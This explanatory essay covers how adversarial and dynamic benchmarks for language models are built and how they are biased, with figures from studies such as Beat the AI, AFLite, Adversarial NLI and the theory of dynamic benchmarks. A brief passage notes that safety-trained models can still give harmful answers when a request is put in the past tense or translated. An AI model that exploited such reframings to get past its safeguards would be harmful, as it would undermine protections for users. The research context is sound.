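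Renewing the questions, as LiveBench does, makes memorised answers useless. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) offers some support for this. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were much worse at guessing a hidden answer option in new machine-written questions than in existing benchmarks. They still guessed some correctly, possibly because the new options followed a pattern.

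When a test's questions are regularly replaced, scores are comparable only within one release because difficulty can shift between releases. In the ImageNet experiment, changing how workers' votes decided which pictures to keep moved accuracy by 14 points, and a monthly test could easily change that much without anyone noticing. Matching the difficulty of each new set would help, but doing this for GSM1k, a single set of simple arithmetic problems, took several rounds of human checks.

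Neither remedy removes artefacts or stops developers from training on questions similar to those in the test. Chatbot Arena's prompts were new every day, but models still did better after training on earlier ones.

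## Overfitting to the model being attacked

Questions newly written against a target model can't be in its training data, so they avoid the problem of memorised answers. But when test makers keep questions because one model failed on them, other models' scores depend partly on how many of that model's errors they share. Test makers cause this overfitting by fitting the questions to a model, whereas developers overfit to a fixed test set by tuning their models to its questions.

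### A test made of one model's errors

Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 ordinary questions. Model A gets 100 wrong. Model B gets 50 wrong, all among A's 100. Model C gets 150 wrong, and its errors are independent of A's, so it fails on 15% of the questions A got wrong and 15% of the rest. A test maker then keeps only the 100 questions that A got wrong.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 questions | Score on A's 100 errors |
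|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B | 95% | 50% |
| C | 85% | 85% |

C is the worst of the three models on the full set but the best on the new test, which contains only questions that A got wrong. The new test leaves out 135 of C's 150 mistakes because A got those questions right.

More generally, let $e_A$ and $e_M$ be the error rates of A and some other model M, and let $e_{AM}$ be the share of questions that both get wrong. M's score on A's errors is

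$$1 - \frac{e_{AM}}{e_A} = (1 - e_M) - \frac{e_{AM} - e_A e_M}{e_A}$$

On the right, $1 - e_M$ is M's ordinary accuracy. The fraction after it measures how much more often A and M fail together than they would by chance. The fraction is zero for C. For B it is 0.45, which lowers the score from 95% to 50%, and for A it is 0.90, which lowers the score from 90% to 0%. A high score on A's errors can therefore mean that a model is accurate, or only that it fails on different questions from A.

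Human writers don't draw from a fixed pool of 1,000 questions, but the same reasoning applies to all the questions they try, because only the ones the target model gets wrong end up in the test.

### Three targets in "Beat the AI"

In "Beat the AI", Bartolo and colleagues collected separate sets of questions against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, so we can see how much the questions depend on the model being attacked. Each set has 12,000 questions, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 each for development and testing. Writers beat the model when the word overlap (F1) between its answer and theirs was 40% or less.

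| Target | Exact match on SQuAD | Writers' success rate | Answerable questions | People's F1 | Exact match on its own questions after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 65.5% | 59.4% | 88.0% | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| BERT | 82.7% | 47.1% | 85.4% | 74.3% | 19.7% |
| RoBERTa | 86.9% | 44.0% | 82.6% | 72.0% | 15.7% |

As the target models improved, writers beat them less often, and the questions that did beat them were harder for people. Three other people tried to answer each development and test question, and Bartolo and colleagues threw out any question that none of the three answered as the writer intended. Even on the remaining questions, people's F1 on the development sets fell from 76.9% to 72.0%. But on the test sets, people's exact match, the share of answers with exactly the intended words, rose slightly between BiDAF and BERT (62.6% to 63.9%) before falling to 58.7% for RoBERTa.

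The last column comes from a test of how much the questions depended on luck. Each target scored 0% exact match on its own questions by construction. Bartolo and colleagues then trained each model ten more times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples. Average scores rose to between 10.7% and 19.7%. The retrained models were no better at reading than the originals; they failed on a slightly different set of questions, as C does compared with A. It is fairer to compare a new model with the retrained BERT than with the original, because a comparison with the original's 0% would credit the new model with about 20 points that retraining alone can produce.

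However, the retrained copies still failed on more than 80% of the questions that the originals had gotten wrong, while people got about 60% exactly right. So the writers had mainly found questions that are hard for that kind of model with that training, plus a smaller number that one copy happened to get wrong.

Bartolo and colleagues also tested each model on the questions written to fool the other two. They trained the models on SQuAD alone and averaged the exact-match scores over ten runs.

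| Questions written against | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model (SQuAD) | 56.7% | 74.8% | 73.2% |
| BiDAF | 11.6% | 46.4% | 48.9% |
| BERT | 8.6% | 24.4% | 31.3% |
| RoBERTa | 8.3% | 17.3% | 16.1% |

BERT and RoBERTa are close on SQuAD and on the questions aimed at BiDAF. On the questions aimed at BERT, RoBERTa leads by 6.9 points, and on the questions aimed at RoBERTa it trails by 1.2. The pattern remained after both models trained on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets together, with RoBERTa 3 points ahead on BERT's questions and 1.4 behind on its own. (For a retrained BERT on its own test questions, the paper gives 18.9% in one place and 24.4% in another. With the lower figure, BERT's disadvantage would be larger.)

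Stronger target models led people to write questions that were harder for every model. BiDAF did slightly worse on the questions aimed at BERT and RoBERTa than on those aimed at itself, and BERT did worse on those aimed at RoBERTa than on its own. Being the target lowered a model's score further, but this effect was smaller.

### Adversarial filtering and AFLite

Collecting and checking the questions for "Beat the AI" cost about $27,000. A cheaper way to make a test harder is adversarial filtering, in which test makers keep only the existing questions that a chosen model gets wrong. Researchers usually call that model the adversary.

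The best-known version is AFLite (Lightweight Adversarial Filtering). It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a large set of commonsense problems. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues then worked out the theory behind it and tried it on other datasets in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020).

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the data, then discard that part. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 problems for this.
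2. Run the adversary on every remaining example and record its internal representation of the example, which is a long list of numbers.
3. Split the remaining examples at random many times. For each split, train a simple linear classifier on the representations in one part and have it predict the labels in the other.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
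5. Remove the $k$ examples with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than $k$ reach a set threshold $\tau$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than $k$ examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

A linear classifier can only add up weighted evidence from the numbers it receives, so if it predicts a label reliably, some fairly simple pattern must connect the adversary's representation with the answer. HANS depended on people guessing which shortcut models were taking, but AFLite can remove examples of a pattern that nobody has noticed. AFLite also takes little computation because it runs the adversary only once, at the start, whereas an earlier filtering method had to retrain its model on every pass.

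Le Bras and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. They arranged points in concentric circles, so that no straight line could separate the two classes, and then gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the class, which let a linear classifier do the task. After AFLite removed most of the points with these features, the linear classifier failed again, while a classifier that could draw curved boundaries still succeeded.

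On real data, with RoBERTa as the adversary, AFLite cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. A random cut to the same size lowered it only to 88.3%. The accuracy of a RoBERTa that saw only the hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. Guessing gives about 33%, so filtering removed much of the hypothesis-only signal but left some. There is also evidence that the discarded examples had been teaching shortcuts. RoBERTa did better on the trick questions in HANS when trained on the 182,000 examples kept by a milder run than when trained on all of SNLI. For the rule about unbroken runs of words, its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3%.

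People's accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may throw out questions that are easy for good reasons. They also present the filtered set as a better benchmark, partly because people still do well on it and models don't. Before filtering, RoBERTa was 4.5 points ahead of people, and afterwards it was 15.2 points behind. Some of that gap comes from the method, because the filter selects for RoBERTa's errors and not for people's, which puts people in the position of model C. A filter that kept the questions people got wrong would presumably move the gap the other way.

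### Eighteen adversaries

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of adversary matters. They used each of 18 language models, from small versions of BERT's design to the much stronger DeBERTa, to filter four datasets: SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA). They then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

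Phang and colleagues changed AFLite so that it filtered only the test questions. They trained the linear classifiers on training examples alone, then used them to decide which test questions to remove. They fully trained the models under test on the unfiltered data, separately from the partly trained copies used for filtering, and averaged the results over three random runs of each.

As in "Beat the AI", stronger adversaries produced harder tests. Most of the models scored 80% to 90% on MNLI, but none scored above 45% on the questions that remained after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. When a model shared its base model (the pretrained network it started from) with the adversary, it usually fell several places and never rose. The only models that didn't fall this way were the weakest, which were already near the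 bottom.

Phang and colleagues offer two explanations for the unstable rankings. Filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or a strong adversary may leave mostly questions on which every model is close to guessing, so that chance decides the order. With the strongest adversaries on SNLI and MNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%. If 1,000 questions were left, a score of 40% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and models that close would easily swap places. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied. Noise therefore probably explains much of the reshuffling, but it can't explain why models so consistently lost places on the questions filtered with their own base model.

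The filter also disproportionately kept questions on which people disagree. SNLI and MNLI include questions on which only three of five people agreed. The stronger the adversary, the lower the average agreement on the questions that remained, whereas agreement was consistently high on the questions removed in the first pass. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the low-agreement questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. These questions make up a larger share of the filtered test than of the original, but if a question has no clear answer, a model that disagrees with the majority label hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such questions and asking models to predict how people's answers divide.

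Phang and colleagues found weaker signs of the same bias in questions written by people. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored near chance, while RoBERTa, the target in those rounds, scored clearly below it. Only two of the 18 models had been targets of human writers, so they drew no firm conclusion. The 2022 version of their paper added tests made with TextFooler, a program that alters existing examples, and again reported that rankings could depend heavily on the adversary.

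### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree with the makers of Dynabench about what is wrong with fixed benchmarks, but argue that adversarial selection is the wrong way to repair them. They use the term "adversarial filtering" broadly enough to include Dynabench, because there too a question's place in the test depends on a model getting it wrong.

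Their argument starts from the purpose of a benchmark. If one system clearly outscores another, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. A benchmark can provide such evidence only if it covers the full range of skills the task requires and its labels are reliable.

Failure by current models does not make a benchmark good. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a test made up entirely of those mistakes, however strange or badly labelled the questions are. A good benchmark also doesn't have to make current models fail, since a test with reliable labels and enough questions can separate two models that both do well.

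Adversarial leaderboards reward developers for building a model that makes fewer errors than the adversary, or one that makes different errors. The test leaves out the questions that would expose the different errors, because the adversary answered them correctly. Bowman and Dahl suggest that someone could exploit this by pretraining a new model on data that deliberately excludes everything the adversary learned from, which would produce a real-life model C. A model can also gain this kind of advantage unintentionally. In the Adversarial NLI results, when both models had trained only on SNLI and MNLI, BERT scored higher than the stronger RoBERTa on both rounds aimed at RoBERTa. Both scored below chance, so the order is weak evidence of either model's skill, but a leaderboard would have ranked BERT first.

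Adversarial selection also removes questions that test skills the adversary has already mastered. If the adversary handles negation perfectly, none of the selected questions will involve it, and a later model that can't handle negation will lose no points. Bowman and Dahl add that repeatedly targeting the adversary's weak points tends to make a dataset less varied. The 20-round study by Wallace and colleagues found that human-written adversarial questions were more varied than ordinary ones by its measures of vocabulary and similarity. Those measures don't count skills, though, so a test could have varied wording and still have no questions about negation.

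Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary test sets directly, with better methods of writing questions, more careful labelling, enough questions to detect small differences, and separate tests for social bias. This would avoid dependence on an adversary, but they admit it would be expensive and that nobody yet knows the best way to bring expert knowledge into large-scale question writing.

### How far models share their errors

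The objection is strongest when some models share the target model's errors much more than others do. If all good models failed on the same questions, a test built from the target's errors would be fair to the others. If their errors were independent, the test would measure the other models' ordinary accuracy and be misleading only about the target.

In response to the criticism that Dynabench's questions depend on the target model, Kiela and colleagues cite Adversarial NLI, where results did not differ dramatically between models. After training on all the data, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet scored within 5 points of each other on both rounds aimed at RoBERTa. XLNet's small lead on those rounds is consistent with RoBERTa being at a slight disadvantage as the target. However, the three models had similar designs and had all trained on the same adversarial questions.

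*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence for large language models. It compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same base design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

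*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* describes a stronger version of this pattern. In this 2026 test of 15 models, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These figures measure whether models that fail give the same wrong answer, but the worked example depends on whether they fail on the same questions. In the Colombian test, agreement was high among the models that failed, yet only 1.6% of the questions were answered wrongly by all 15 models. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate agreement, because two models that both give the correct answer are counted as sharing an error.

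Still, the results partly support adversarial tests, because a question that exploits a misconception in one leading model will often make others fail too, and this should become more common as models improve. That support is limited, though, because models from the target's own family are likely to share more of its errors than competing models do. It also isn't always possible to tell which models are related. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between one model from Google and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

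### Several targets instead of one

Bartolo and colleagues and Kiela and colleagues both suggest targeting an ensemble of several models at once. Kiela and colleagues recommend including models of different designs, each with several random starts. They concede that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet, and say an ensemble is a reasonable stand-in for future models only if its members are already fairly good at the task.

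In the worked example, suppose the test maker keeps only the questions that A and C both got wrong, and that C's errors are also independent of B's. About 15 of the 1,000 questions remain. A and C score zero and B scores about 50%, so B, the best model, now ranks first. But another model with C's accuracy and its own independent errors would score 85% and beat B. Adding C to the ensemble removes C's unfair advantage, but the next model outside the ensemble gets the same advantage. This filtering also discards nearly all the questions. With the Colombian questions, requiring all 15 models to fail would leave 1.6% of the test.

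Test makers therefore tend to use softer rules. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) measured how these rules affect the models on the panel. BigCodeBench-Hard, a programming test, keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models can solve. With eight models on the panel, one model's vote decides whether a task stays only if exactly three of the other seven solve it. The test then drops the task if the eighth model solves it and keeps it otherwise, so any task kept by that model's vote is one it failed. Li proves that a model's own vote can never raise its score on the resulting test under any rule of this kind.

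How much a panel member's score drops depends on the size of the panel. Li drew random panels from stored results and compared each member's score with the score it got when an outside model voted in its place.

| Test | Smaller panel | Loss | Larger panel | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 models | 4.07 points | 96 models | 0.39 points |
| MMLU | 8 models | 6.48 points | 64 models | 1.03 points |

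Part of the loss remained on answers that had not been used in the vote. When Li scored the same eight-model panels on a different wording of the BigCodeBench tasks, members still lost 1.24 points. When four of the eight panel members came from one family, models in that family outside the panel also lost 0.66 points on average compared with a more mixed panel.

Li also looked for the bias in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark in actual use. MMLU-Pro excludes MMLU questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly, and four of those eight belonged to the Llama 2 family. On the remaining MMLU questions, the five panel models with stored results did 1.68 points worse than outside models of similar overall accuracy. Llama-2-13b did 5.36 points worse, while Yi-6B did about 1 point better. Of 2,775 pairs of models, 261 swapped places in the ranking, compared with the 16 to 39 expected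 for a random subset of the same size. But nearly all of these swaps involved models close to guessing. Among models that scored at least 30% on the remaining questions, 7 of 595 pairs swapped, which is within the range expected by chance.

That result supports Phang's second explanation, that rankings become unstable mainly when a test is too hard for the models taking it. The one clear exception came when Li added models built from the panel members. Thirty-six pairs then changed order by more than chance could explain, and the model that fell behind was always a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. The evidence is limited because it uses stored results from old models, human reviewers also removed some questions from MMLU-Pro after the panel had voted, and the tests come from filtering rather than from human writers. A writer who attacks a single model is closer to a panel of one,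 where the effect on the target is largest.

Researchers can also use a panel of models to remove easy questions without concentrating on errors. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, counted a question as easy only if seven models from different organisations all answered it correctly with more than 80% confidence. They removed all but a random tenth of these questions, keeping some so that the test could still detect whether a future model had lost those skills. They also removed near-duplicates and questions that all seven models could answer from the options alone. This shrank ARC by 69% and MMLU by 43%, yet the rankings of 29 models hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98). Removing questions that all seven models get right lowers each model's count of correct answers equally, so it can't change their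 order. It could still favour a model outside the panel that would have failed some of those questions, but apparently this made little difference.

*EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for environmental models such as those that predict river flow, uses a different safeguard. The organisers keep a type of failure for the next round only if several models share it, because they attribute a failure by a single model to that model alone. They then check whether the task is possible at all by comparing the models with a conventional one calibrated for each river basin. If the conventional model also fails, they treat the case as a probable fault in the data. Human answerers provide the equivalent check in "Beat the AI".

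The direction of the bias depends on what the test makers select for. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept harmful questions only if models from at least two of five families refused to answer them. Refusing is the safe response, so this filter could help those families rather than hurt them. *JMedEthicBench* compares 15 models from the five families with three models from other families, and attributes the large difference between the groups to the strength of Claude and GPT models. With only three models in the comparison group, it is hard to rule out that the filter also contributed.

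Using models to build a test doesn't necessarily bias it if nobody selects for those models' failures. *AutoBaxBuilder*, a program that writes tests of secure coding, used one set of models to write the tasks and then repeated the process in 2025 with an entirely different set. The two versions ranked models similarly, with a correlation above 0.9, and neither set of models did systematically better or worse on its own tasks. The second version had only 40 scenarios, so a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

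### Ordinary tests alongside adversarial ones

Kiela and colleagues also recommend testing models on both ordinary and adversarial questions. This answers the part of Bowman and Dahl's objection that ensembles leave open. In the worked example, a model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its scores on the questions A got wrong and the questions A got right. This is $0.1 \times 50\% + 0.9 \times 100\% = 95\%$ for B and $0.1 \times 85\% + 0.9 \times 85\% = 85\%$ for C. An adversarial test measures only accuracy on the questions A got wrong, which are one tenth of the total. Adding an ordinary test would show that C is the weakest model, and a model that could no longer handle negation would lose points on it.

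The remedy works only if the ordinary test is still informative. Many researchers turned to adversarial questions because their ordinary tests were saturated or leaked. A test on which every model scores 99% would not expose C. Questions written by people also have no equivalent of the one-tenth weight, because nobody knows how often they come up in ordinary use.

Bowman and Dahl themselves see a place for adversarial competitions alongside conventional benchmarks. Writers would attack each of several systems, and the organisers would compare how hard it was to find valid errors in each. Because every model is attacked, none can gain by failing on different questions from the others. Writers who tried random questions from the worked example would succeed against A 10% of the time, B 5% and C 15%, which puts the models in the right order. Real writers do much better than random, so the comparison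 is fair only if they are equally skilled and persistent against every system. "Beat the AI" came close to being such a competition, and its writers' success rates put the three models it tested in the same order as their original SQuAD scores.

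## What happens over many rounds

Dynabench proposed using adversarial questions to improve models as well as test them. Writers would find a model's errors, researchers would train the next model on them, and each cycle would leave fewer errors to find. Adversarial NLI showed that training on adversarial questions does raise scores on other adversarial questions. It is harder to establish whether it also helps with questions that nobody designed to fool a model, because that requires a comparison with training on ordinary questions by similar writers about the same passages.

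### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

Kaushik and colleagues made this comparison with 741 question writers and 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. They randomly assigned the writers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA or to write with no model. Everyone wrote five questions per passage and earned $0.75 for the five. Writers who faced a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

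A question that fools a model differs from an ordinary one because its writer tried to fool the model and because the attempt worked. To separate these two effects, Kaushik and colleagues built three sets of questions from the passages with at least one question that fooled BERT. If two of a passage's five adversarial questions fooled BERT, those two went into a "fooled" set, two chosen at random from the same five went into a "random" set, and two of the five ordinary questions about that passage went into a "standard" set. The three sets therefore have the same number of questions about any given passage, and each has 11,330 training questions. Comparing the standard and random sets shows the effect of trying to fool BERT, and comparing the random and fooled sets shows the effect of keeping only the attempts that worked.

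They built three more sets in the same way for ELECTRA, then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set. The test questions came from the three adversarial sets of "Beat the AI" and from 12 outside datasets on subjects including biomedical research, school textbooks and trivia. The table averages the published exact-match scores for models trained on the three BERT sets.

| Model | Tested on | Trained on standard set | Trained on random set | Trained on fooled set |
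|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3 adversarial sets | 17.7% | 19.5% | 16.9% |
| RoBERTa | 3 adversarial sets | 24.3% | 33.5% | 32.8% |
| ELECTRA | 3 adversarial sets | 20.6% | 24.0% | 20.6% |
| BERT | 12 outside datasets | 33.2% | 30.2% | 23.4% |
| RoBERTa | 12 outside datasets | 43.9% | 42.6% | 38.0% |
| ELECTRA | 12 outside datasets | 35.9% | 34.5% | 29.5% |

On the adversarial sets, RoBERTa gained about 9 points from training on attempts to fool BERT, whether or not the attempts had worked. BERT and ELECTRA gained only 2 or 3 points from a random sample of the attempts and nothing from the successful ones alone. The benefit therefore came from writers trying to fool a model, and keeping only the successful attempts did not increase it.

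On the outside datasets, all three models did best after training on ordinary questions. BERT did significantly worse with adversarial training on 9 of the 12, and by more than 10 points on 6 of those. Most of the loss came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. For RoBERTa, having writers try to fool BERT lowered scores by 1.3 points on average, and keeping only the questions that succeeded lowered them by another 4.6. One possible reason is wrong answers in the training data. People checked only about a fifth of the questions, and when a writer marks the wrong answer, a model that gives the right one appears to have been fooled. The set of questions that fooled the model probably contains more of these mistakes than the random set.

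Adversarial training did help RoBERTa on DROP, one of the 12 datasets, whose questions often require arithmetic with numbers from the passage. RoBERTa scored 38.1% on DROP after training on the random set and 24.4% after training on the standard set. But DROP is itself adversarial, because its writers could submit only questions that a model had answered wrongly. Writers who tried to fool BERT also wrote more numerical questions than ordinary writers did.

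Developers would rarely train on adversarial questions alone, so Kaushik and colleagues also added each set to the 23,100 ordinary questions used to train the original models. With only those original questions, RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the outside datasets. Adding the standard set raised this to 47.7% and adding the random set raised it to 47.0%, but adding the fooled set, which contained 11,330 successful adversarial questions, lowered it to 42.2%.

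A test on familiar questions would not have shown this damage. On held-out questions of the original kind, RoBERTa scored 73.5% before the fooled set was added and 72.6% afterwards. Kiela and colleagues recommend mixing adversarial and ordinary training data, partly because models trained on both in "Beat the AI" did as well on SQuAD as before, or slightly better. That result is consistent with the randomised study, but it covers only familiar questions, on which mixing does little harm.

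### Twenty rounds on ten passages

The randomised study had only one round, so its writers never faced a model that had learned from its earlier mistakes. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the benefits would take many rounds to appear, as writers found new kinds of question to fool each improved model, until the training data covered most of what the task requires.

Running Adversarial NLI for 20 rounds would have taken years, so researchers shrank the task to ten passages from Project Gutenberg, a free library of older books. The passages covered subjects such as the cause of sound, the death of Socrates and signs of bad weather. With so few passages, each round could noticeably improve the model, and a round took only about a day.

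Three separate groups wrote statements at the same time: one with no model, one against a fixed RoBERTa, and one against a RoBERTa that the researchers retrained after each round on everything its group had written so far. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, ten at a time about one passage, and writers earned a bonus for each confirmed model error. At least three other people labelled each statement. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and the researchers kept it only if four of the five agreed. Over the 20 rounds, writers' success rate stayed roughly the same against the fixed model and fell against the updated one.

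For the final test, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 new statements about the same ten passages without trying them on a model. Wallace and colleagues removed 21 statements because too few people chose the intended label, then used the rest to compare RoBERTa models trained on each group's data.

Ordinary data gave the best results after the first four rounds. Its benefits then levelled off, while models trained on adversarial data kept improving. By round 20, the model trained on data from the updated-model group scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which must therefore have scored about 79%. The model trained on the fixed-model group's data scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. The updated-model group had 6,911 statements that passed checking, compared with 7,684 ordinary ones, so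 the amount of data does not explain its better result.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that the slow start occurred because a model has trouble learning from a small set of varied, difficult examples. That would also help explain why a single round helped so little in the randomised study. Its training sets had about three questions per passage, compared with about 700 statements per passage by the end of the 20 rounds.

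Adversarial statements cost about twice as much as ordinary ones because they took longer to write and check. Kiela and colleagues report a similar difference for earlier datasets. Adversarial NLI cost an average of about $1.00 per example, compared with $0.50 per checked example for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. Wallace and colleagues still considered adversarial data better value in the long run because adding more ordinary data no longer helped much.

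The data also helped ALBERT, a model with a different design that no writer had attacked. ALBERT scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. Compared with the ordinary data, the updated-model data cut ALBERT's errors by 16% and RoBERTa's by 26%. Part of the benefit, but not most of it, therefore seems to have been specific to the kind of model under attack.

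People scored 93.2% on the expert test, almost 9 points above the best RoBERTa model, even though the test covered the same ten passages as the training data. The experts also wrote the test to be challenging, so it probably favours models trained on difficult statements.

After training on any of the three groups' data, the final models did only about as well on HANS and on MNLI's mismatched genres as the starting model had. Ordinary data didn't help either, so the problem wasn't specific to adversarial writing. The starting model had already trained on MNLI, and 7,000 statements about ten passages were unlikely to teach it much about genres such as letters or the 9/11 Commission's report. The experiment shows that many adversarial rounds can produce better training data for a narrow domain, but it was too small to show whether the same is true for language in general.

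Researchers have found a similar limit when training large language models to resist attempts to draw harmful answers from them. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that the training sets are too small to cover the variety of ordinary language. Models trained this way can still answer a harmful request when someone puts it in the past tense or translates it into another language.

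But adversarial training doesn't always damage other abilities. *Loyal Agents* (2026) used an adversary to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to protect the interests of the person it acts for. The model's scores rose slightly on all four outside benchmarks, including from 88.9% to 92.6% on GSM8K. This was one training run of one model, compared with the same model before training, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary training would have done better.

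### Why three rounds can square the error

Neither experiment shows how far the cycle could go in principle. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes dynamic benchmarks as attempts to make a virtue of data feedback loops, in which models influence the data that later models learn from. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out what such a loop can guarantee. Their model of it repeats three steps:

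1. Model builders train a model on the current mix of questions. It gets at most a share $e$ of that mix wrong.
2. Writers find all the questions of interest that the model gets wrong.
3. Organisers make a new mix, with equal weight for the original questions and for the errors from each round so far.

All the models then answer each question by majority vote. In the simplest case, every question has two possible answers, all the labels are correct, some model could answer every question correctly, and the original questions are representative of the questions of interest.

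If model builders could always reach zero error on the mix, no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake. With three models, at most one would be wrong on any question, so the majority vote would always be right.

If $e = 0.05$, the first model gets up to 5% of questions wrong. Half of the second model's mix is the first model's errors, and the other half is original questions. Since the second model gets at most 5% of the whole mix wrong, it can get at most 10% of either half wrong. It therefore repeats at most 10% of the first model's errors, or 0.5% of all questions.

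The third model's mix has three equal parts: the original questions, the first model's errors and the second model's errors. It can get at most 15% of any part wrong. It shares at most 0.75% of all questions with the first model's errors (15% of 5%) and at most 1.5% with the second model's (15% of 10%). The vote is wrong only if at least two models are wrong on the same question, which happens on at most

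$$2e^2 + 3e^2 + 6e^2 = 11e^2$$

of all questions. For $e = 0.05$, that is 0.5% + 0.75% + 1.5% = 2.75%, compared with 5% for the first model alone. These worst cases cannot all occur together, so the real error would be lower.

Squaring helps most when models are already accurate. With $e = 1\%$, the bound of $11e^2$ is 0.11%, about a ninth of the original error. When $e$ is above about 9%, $11e^2$ is larger than $e$, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

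If the original questions are not representative, the bound grows by $8ed$. Here $d$ is the most that any two possible models' rate of disagreement can differ between the original questions and the questions of interest. With $e = 0.05$ and $d = 0.1$, the first model could get up to 15% of the questions of interest wrong, and the three-model vote up to 6.75%. The cycle can therefore partly make up for a poor starting dataset, which was a goal of Dynabench.

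### Why more rounds may not help

Each new round adds a part to the training mix, so every part counts for less. The 20th model trains on 20 equal parts, each 5% of the mix. It could get every question in one part wrong, even the part with all the original questions, and still meet its target of 5% error. Shirali and colleagues call this a form of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old ability as a model learns something new.

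They prove that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the parts, there are problems on which the vote can stay wrong on at least $e^2/8$ of questions. In the problem they construct, every model fails on the same small core of questions, so no vote can correct those errors. The core makes up only 2.5% of each model's errors when $e = 0.05$, so the next model can fail on it again and still meet its target. The rest of each model's errors are new at first, but after 40 rounds, models start to repeat whole sets of earlier errors that have little weight in the current mix.

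Three rounds guarantee an error of order $e^2$, and no number of further rounds can guarantee a lower order. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* page summarises this as a proof that progress "can stall after a few iterations". The proof shows this only for some problems. The two bounds are also far apart. With $e = 0.05$, the three-round guarantee is 2.75% and the lower bound, $e^2/8$, is about 0.03%, so further rounds could reduce the error 88-fold without contradicting the theorem.

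Shirali and colleagues also tried a nested design, which replaces each single model with the vote from a complete three-round benchmark. Writers find the errors of the first three-model vote, and organisers include them in the starting mix for the second benchmark. The third benchmark starts with the errors of both earlier votes. The final answer is the majority of the three votes, so the design needs nine models. The benchmarks have to run one after another because teams working at the same time might find the same errors.

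Squaring the error twice would give an error of order $e^4$, but the nested design guarantees only order $e^3$. The proof's full bound is $543e^3$, which is 6.8% when $e = 0.05$, worse than the 5% of a single model. The nested guarantee is better than the simple one only when $e$ is below about 2%. At $e = 0.01$, the nested bound is about 0.05% and the simple bound is 0.11%. The researchers constructed a problem for the nested design too, where errors remain on $e^3/2$ of questions.

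Another approach uses each round's errors to directly change a single, increasingly complex model instead of adding them to a benchmark. It resembles boosting, an older method that combines many weak models into a strong one, and in theory it can bring the error to zero. But one version is too slow for large problems, and the other would require organisers to recalculate a weight for every possible question.

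### Simulations without writers

Shirali and colleagues simulated the cycle on CIFAR-10 and on 50,000 examples from SNLI to see whether such bad outcomes occur outside a constructed problem. They first trained a small network on each dataset and kept only the examples it got right, so a perfect solution existed. In each round they trained a new network of the same design, simulating the human writers by giving more weight to examples that earlier networks had got wrong.

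The experiments included 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, each lasting at least 20 rounds. On average, the majority vote's error levelled off above zero on both datasets, although the SNLI results fluctuated more. On CIFAR-10, runs that were doing well tended to keep doing well, while poor runs stayed poor despite the extra rounds.

The researchers also checked whether poor runs resembled their constructed problem. They measured the share of errors common to pairs of networks that the majority vote also got wrong. A high share suggests that the networks keep failing on the same core. On CIFAR-10, the share after four rounds correlated at 0.46 with the vote's error after 25 rounds. On SNLI, the share after six rounds correlated at 0.68 with the vote's final error. The vote's own error at those early points barely predicted its final error. This is fairly good evidence that a shared core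 of errors contributes to the stalling.

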